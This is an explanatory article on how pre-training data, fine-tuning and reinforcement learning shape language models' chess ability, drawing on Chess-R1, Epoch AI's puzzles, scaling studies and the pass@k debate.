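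The newest models have played so few games that their order is uncertain. Ratings also depend heavily on the test. The 2026 ranking that put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 used a different scale and may have presented the games differently. But this list rates gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the reasoning models on the same scale, and the best reasoning models are now clearly ahead.

Among models that answer without reasoning, though, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still ranks first, three years after its release. It also continues a game record directly, which suits this task. Later general models are far more capable in other fields, but none on the list comes within 900 points of it without reasoning. Recent progress at chess has therefore come almost entirely from models that analyse a position before they move, rather than from better immediate predictions.

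Ratings still mix positions where the natural move is good with positions where it is a mistake. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) comes closer to testing the 70/30 position. Epoch AI had Stockfish play games at reduced strength, then picked 100 positions with a single best move that the weakened engine had missed. It left out positions where the answer was an obvious capture, so a model can't do well just by taking pieces. However, people might not have made the same mistakes as the weakened engine.

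Epoch AI's test, published in December 2025, lets models write up to a million tokens before they answer. At publication, no leading model got 40% of the puzzles right. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the two best, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%. The times they reported were a few minutes per puzzle or less. Reasoning models have become much stronger since then, so the first result isn't a reliable guide to their current level.

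## How much depends on what was seen in pre-training

Reward can only strengthen moves that a model tries, and what it tries at first depends on the text it learned from. The same rewards may therefore make one model good at chess and leave another mediocre. Pre-training on chess could give a model knowledge of the game, such as how the pieces move and which moves are worth considering. It could also give the model a tendency to play to win, and most experiments don't separate this tendency from the knowledge.

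### The 1800 filter

Companies publish little about their training data, so outsiders mostly have to guess how much chess a model has seen. OpenAI did disclose, in the appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games in PGN, but only games with players rated 1800 or higher. It isn't clear whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games.

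This filter removes much of online chess. *ChessGPT* (2023), which describes a large collection of chess data from the internet, reports that most Lichess ratings lie between 1000 and 2000.

The filter changes what a plain predictor does in the 70/30 position. Suppose the corpus also holds 100 games in which players rated 1800 or higher reached that position, and 97 of them played g6 (these figures are invented too). Without the filter, 703 of the 1,100 games contain the losing knight move, so a calibrated predictor gives it 64%. With the filter, the predictor gives it 3%, and at a temperature near zero it always plays g6. The training method is the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the moves of the model trained on filtered games might well conclude that it was trying to win.

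The filter selects players by strength, not by whether they won, so the data still include the losers' moves. The OpenAI researchers also note that the recorded moves aren't always the best ones. Where most players rated 1800 go wrong, a model trained on the filtered games will too. But filtering makes such positions rarer and harder to find, so the model's aims are harder to test.

If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did learn from these games, its strength is easy to explain. Acher rated it at about 1750, roughly level with the weakest players whose games pass the filter, although the two rating scales may differ.

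The OpenAI researchers also tested base models from the GPT-4 family on 5,000 chess puzzles, presenting each as the list of moves that led to the position. Larger models solved more of them without further training. Fine-tuning on the solutions to easy puzzles raised the average score but didn't help on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The fine-tuning probably taught the models to give the best move where they could already find it, and added little knowledge of chess.

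### Chess-R1

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess to general models through rewards. Their project, Chess-R1, used Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have roughly 3, 7 and 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates a model's weights based on the rewards. Each prompt listed the legal moves and gave the position in FEN, which describes a whole board in one line of text.

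The researchers compared two rewards:

- Exact move: the model gets 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else.
- Win chance: the model gets the estimated probability of winning after its move, so a decent second choice still earns something. The estimate comes from the large move-value network that Ruoss and colleagues built.

They also fine-tuned a version of each model directly on the best moves, without any reasoning.

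The exact-move reward failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, probably because those models found the solution too rarely to learn from it. The win-chance reward generally worked better, and it beat fine-tuning on the best moves. But every model levelled off at solving 25–30% of puzzles. Chess models rated 1800 solve 66.5%, and Hwang and colleagues estimate that human experts solve 60–80%.

A weak incentive can't easily explain this plateau, because the reward for each move was the model's estimated chance of winning, which is about as direct an incentive to play to win as one could design for a single move.

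Hwang and colleagues then checked whether the models just didn't know how to reason about a position. They fine-tuned two of them on 1,000 chess analyses written by OpenAI's o3 before repeating the reinforcement learning. The models wrote much fuller analyses but reached a similar plateau, and Llama did worse than before.

Two further tests suggested that the models lacked chess knowledge. In one, a model received a position in FEN and between one and five legal moves, and had to write out the resulting position. All three models scored 0.0%, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. In the other, the model had to pick the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned versions were right 52–54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The base versions scored between 13% and 43%, probably because many of their answers weren't in the required form.

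Hwang and colleagues infer that the models had seen too little chess in pre-training and that reinforcement learning alone can't make up for this. They suspect that the same method works in mathematics because pre-training data contain so much of it.

### Other reasons for the plateau

The inference is plausible, but Hwang and colleagues neither measured nor varied the amount of chess in pre-training. The score of 0.0% is also less bad than it looks, because the FEN for a typical middle-game position has about 50 characters and a single wrong character presumably counts as failure. A model that got each character right 90% of the time, independently, would produce a correct FEN about once in 200 attempts.

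Hwang and colleagues tried giving the models the full game in PGN and using another notation for moves, but neither helped measurably. This counts against the alternative explanation that the models had plenty of chess knowledge that the FEN board format failed to bring out.

The notation may even have made the task easier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VAM* that standard chess notation marks checkmate with "#", so a model given a list of legal moves can pick out a winning one without understanding the board. To avoid this, they had their models name each move by its start and end squares.

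Their own experiment supports a different explanation for some of the plateau, which is that the models kept repeating a few moves and tried too few others. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of the two Qwen2.5 models on 100,000 positions from a dataset aligned with Chess-R1's. Whenever a model's attempts didn't include the best move, a program removed the moves it had tried from the allowed list and prompted the model again. At both sizes, this produced better results on 10,000 new puzzles than ordinary GRPO with the same number of attempts. The 3-billion-weight model trained this way even beat the 7-billion-weight model trained with ordinary GRPO.

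Model size and the amount of chess training may also matter. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion weights that solved almost none of their test puzzles. They had Stockfish solve about 39,000 other puzzles, then gave the solutions to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to explain each one as if it were discovering the answer. After fine-tuning on these explanations, the small model found the right first move in 40.9% of the test puzzles. Reinforcement learning on new puzzles raised this to 48.1%, above the 40.8% that Gemini 3 Flash scored on its own.

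Model size doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since a model with 8 billion weights reached only 42.2% after the same fine-tuning. The number of explanations mattered much more. The small model scored 20.1% with 8,000 explanations and 29.7% with 16,000, and its score was still rising at 39,000. The 1,000 analyses in Chess-R1 may have been too few.

We can't compare 48.1% directly with Chess-R1's 25–30%, because the test puzzles were different and Tang and colleagues also listed the location of every piece in the prompt. But their result suggests that Hwang and colleagues were only partly right. A model seems to need some knowledge of chess before rewards help much, but it can get this knowledge from fine-tuning after pre-training.

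### Controlling the pre-training

To find out how much pre-training matters, researchers have to do it themselves. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, in three stages:

- Pre-training: the models predicted moves in games that people played on Lichess in 2022. The full corpus has 54 billion tokens, with four tokens per move, and covers average ratings from 800 to 3000.
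- Fine-tuning: the models learned to write out several possible continuations of a puzzle position and then choose one. A pre-trained model with 200 million weights had generated the continuations, and a verifier such as Stockfish had picked the best.
- Reinforcement learning: the models earned 1 for playing every move of a puzzle's solution correctly, and otherwise 0.

The models reasoned entirely in chess moves. The researchers removed from the training data every game that passed through a puzzle position, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers.

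They ran the last stage on models of four sizes, each pre-trained for different lengths of time, which gave 36 combinations. This formula describes the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, and C is the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning. L is the next-token loss on human games the model hadn't seen. N is the number of weights, and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C₀ is a reference amount of computing, fixed at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The function f gives the result at C₀, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

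The fitted f rises steeply as the loss falls. These figures, worked out from the researchers' fitted curves, are for puzzles rated between 1600 and 2400:

| Loss per token on human games | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after it (C = C₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

A move takes four tokens, so with each step down the table the model gives the recorded moves about 22% more probability on average. This modest improvement in predicting people's moves, including their mistakes, accompanies a large improvement in finding winning moves.

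Models with lower pre-training loss were almost always more successful later. The rank correlation between loss and success (ignoring the sign, with 1 meaning that the two orders match exactly) was 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning considered and 0.99 at the largest. It was already 0.92 before any reinforcement learning, so pre-training and fine-tuning had largely settled the order.

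Models with more pre-training also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. In the researchers' fits, ten times as many pre-training tokens added about 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to that gain. The number of weights mattered less.

The formula predicted the results of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of about two percentage points. It can't hold indefinitely, because R can't exceed 100%, and on easy puzzles the stronger models were already close to that limit. It was always best to use most of the compute for pre-training, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the compute budget grew.

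### One attempt or sixteen

R counts only the first attempt, a measure that researchers call pass@1. In general, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems.

Pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two puzzles 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is 81%. If training raises one puzzle to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% because the model succeeds more often on average, but pass@16 drops to 50% because it can now solve only one of the two puzzles.

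Shen and colleagues found a milder version of this. Reinforcement learning clearly raised pass@1 in all their runs. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, though it rose for the smallest of the four. More pre-training often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning.

### Which moves gained

Shen and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model with 50 million weights would play each legal move in each puzzle, and tracked how those probabilities changed over 750 steps of reinforcement learning.

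Reinforcement learning did something different from the temperature setting that made ChessFormer stronger. If it had only made the model more confident, its effect would have been like lowering the temperature. But the best-matching temperature, about 0.74, accounted for only 17% of the change in the probabilities.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened right moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it also raised some right moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it strengthened wrong moves more often than it did on easy ones. A wrong move isn't rewarded in its own puzzle, so these increases probably came from habits that were rewarded in other puzzles.

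One hard puzzle resembles an extreme version of the 70/30 position. After pre-training, the model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the right move almost none. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the right move the most likely, although another wrong move kept a large share. In this position, training on results overrode what the model had learned from the game records.

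The written searches also changed. They covered more alternatives at each point but did not go deeper. The moves they considered got better for both sides, and the model more often chose the best line it had found. But few searches contained a long solution in full. The model seems to have learned to consider better candidate moves but made much less progress at calculating far ahead.

### Whether reward adds anything new

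These results bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, or can also lead it to discover new ones.

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

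Lucky guesses might inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In one test, the base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning increased the number of problems a model could solve.

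Guessing is a bigger danger in chess. With 30 legal moves, 16 random guesses include the right one 42% of the time. Shen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by requiring the whole solution, but a test that counts only the first move is a poor measure of ability when k is large.

Shen and colleagues argue that their models did more than sharpen, because some right moves had been nearly absent. But they count a move as nearly absent if its probability is below 5%, which is a generous threshold. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of turning up at least once in 16 attempts, and is almost certain to turn up in 128. Yue and colleagues would say that the model already had that move. The dispute is therefore partly about how unlikely an answer must be before finding it counts as a discovery.

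Some of the remaining disagreement depends on how the problems compare with those seen in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems that took between 2 and 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. When they rewarded the models for solving problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on longer problems too, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on much harder problems didn't have this effect.

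A model also needed to have seen some examples of a subject in pre-training before reinforcement learning helped. Zhang, Neubig and Yue moved the same kind of arithmetic to a new context, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over when the new context made up 1% of the pre-training data, even though those examples were all of the simplest kind, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. The percentages won't transfer to chess, but a similar threshold could explain why Chess-R1 stalled while Shen and colleagues' models kept improving.

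Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, showed that a little help can get a model past such a barrier. For each of five open models, they picked 20 mathematics problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

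Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning might also be part of why researchers so often see sharpening. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Its explanation is that fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions leaves the model little to discover during reinforcement learning. This can't fully explain sharpening, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models weren't fine-tuned before reinforcement learning and still sharpened.

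The evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success to learn from, and that it discovers most when successes are rare but not absent. In the 70/30 position, a model already plays g6 30% of the time, so training only has to make the move more frequent. If the model played g6 once in 10,000 games, ordinary reinforcement learning would probably never discover it.

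### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated part of their study with ordinary text. They pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics, and saved 14 versions, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Again, a lower pre-training loss predicted more success after reinforcement learning, and versions with more pre-training improved faster.

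This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess. But all 14 versions came from one training run of one model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of loss, model size and training time. The researchers didn't repeat their analysis of which answers gained probability, which is much harder when an answer is a page of text rather than one of 30 moves. They warn against using the exact numbers from chess to predict results for language models, partly because their chess models had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and puzzles with a single right answer.

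### Knowledge of a game and the aim of winning it

Shen and colleagues varied how many games their models saw, but not what the players were trying to do. More games gave the models both more information about chess and more examples of people trying to win, so this evidence doesn't establish that a model learns to play to win in pre-training and that rewards only bring this out.

Their results are easier to explain by differences in knowledge than by differences in incentive. Every model got the same reward for solving puzzles, so they all had the same incentive to find the winning move. The models differed in how well they could represent the board and how often they tried good moves. Chess-R1 fits this explanation too, since rewarding a model directly for its chance of winning couldn't make up for not knowing the game. A model can also use knowledge of chess to find bad moves as well as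 good ones, as in Dionisopoulos and colleagues' worst-move task.

The players' aims could still matter, because they affect which moves a model tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns of behaviour that pre-training had introduced, so changing the mix of pre-training text changed which patterns were amplified. A model that learned from attacking players might learn to win by attacking, and one that learned from cautious players might learn to win slowly. The reward would make both models win more, but their style of play would come from the game records.

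Researchers could try to separate knowledge from aim by rewarding Shen and colleagues' pre-trained models for losing. If the models with more pre-training also learned to lose faster, pre-training would mainly have given them knowledge. Slow progress would be harder to interpret. People seldom lose on purpose, so a model trained on their games would rarely try the moves that earn this reward, whether or not it aimed to win. The researchers would therefore have to start training for winning and training for losing from the same success rate.

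A more direct test would vary the games used in pre-training. One model could learn from games in which Stockfish plays its best moves for both sides, and another from games in which it plays its worst. Both would learn the rules and a good deal about which moves matter, but from players with opposite aims. The second model would hardly ever try a good move, so researchers would first have to fine-tune both until they won equally often. They could then reward both for winning. If the second model improved as fast as the first and did as well in unfamiliar positions, the aim behind the original games would have had little effect on the models beyond the moves they learned.
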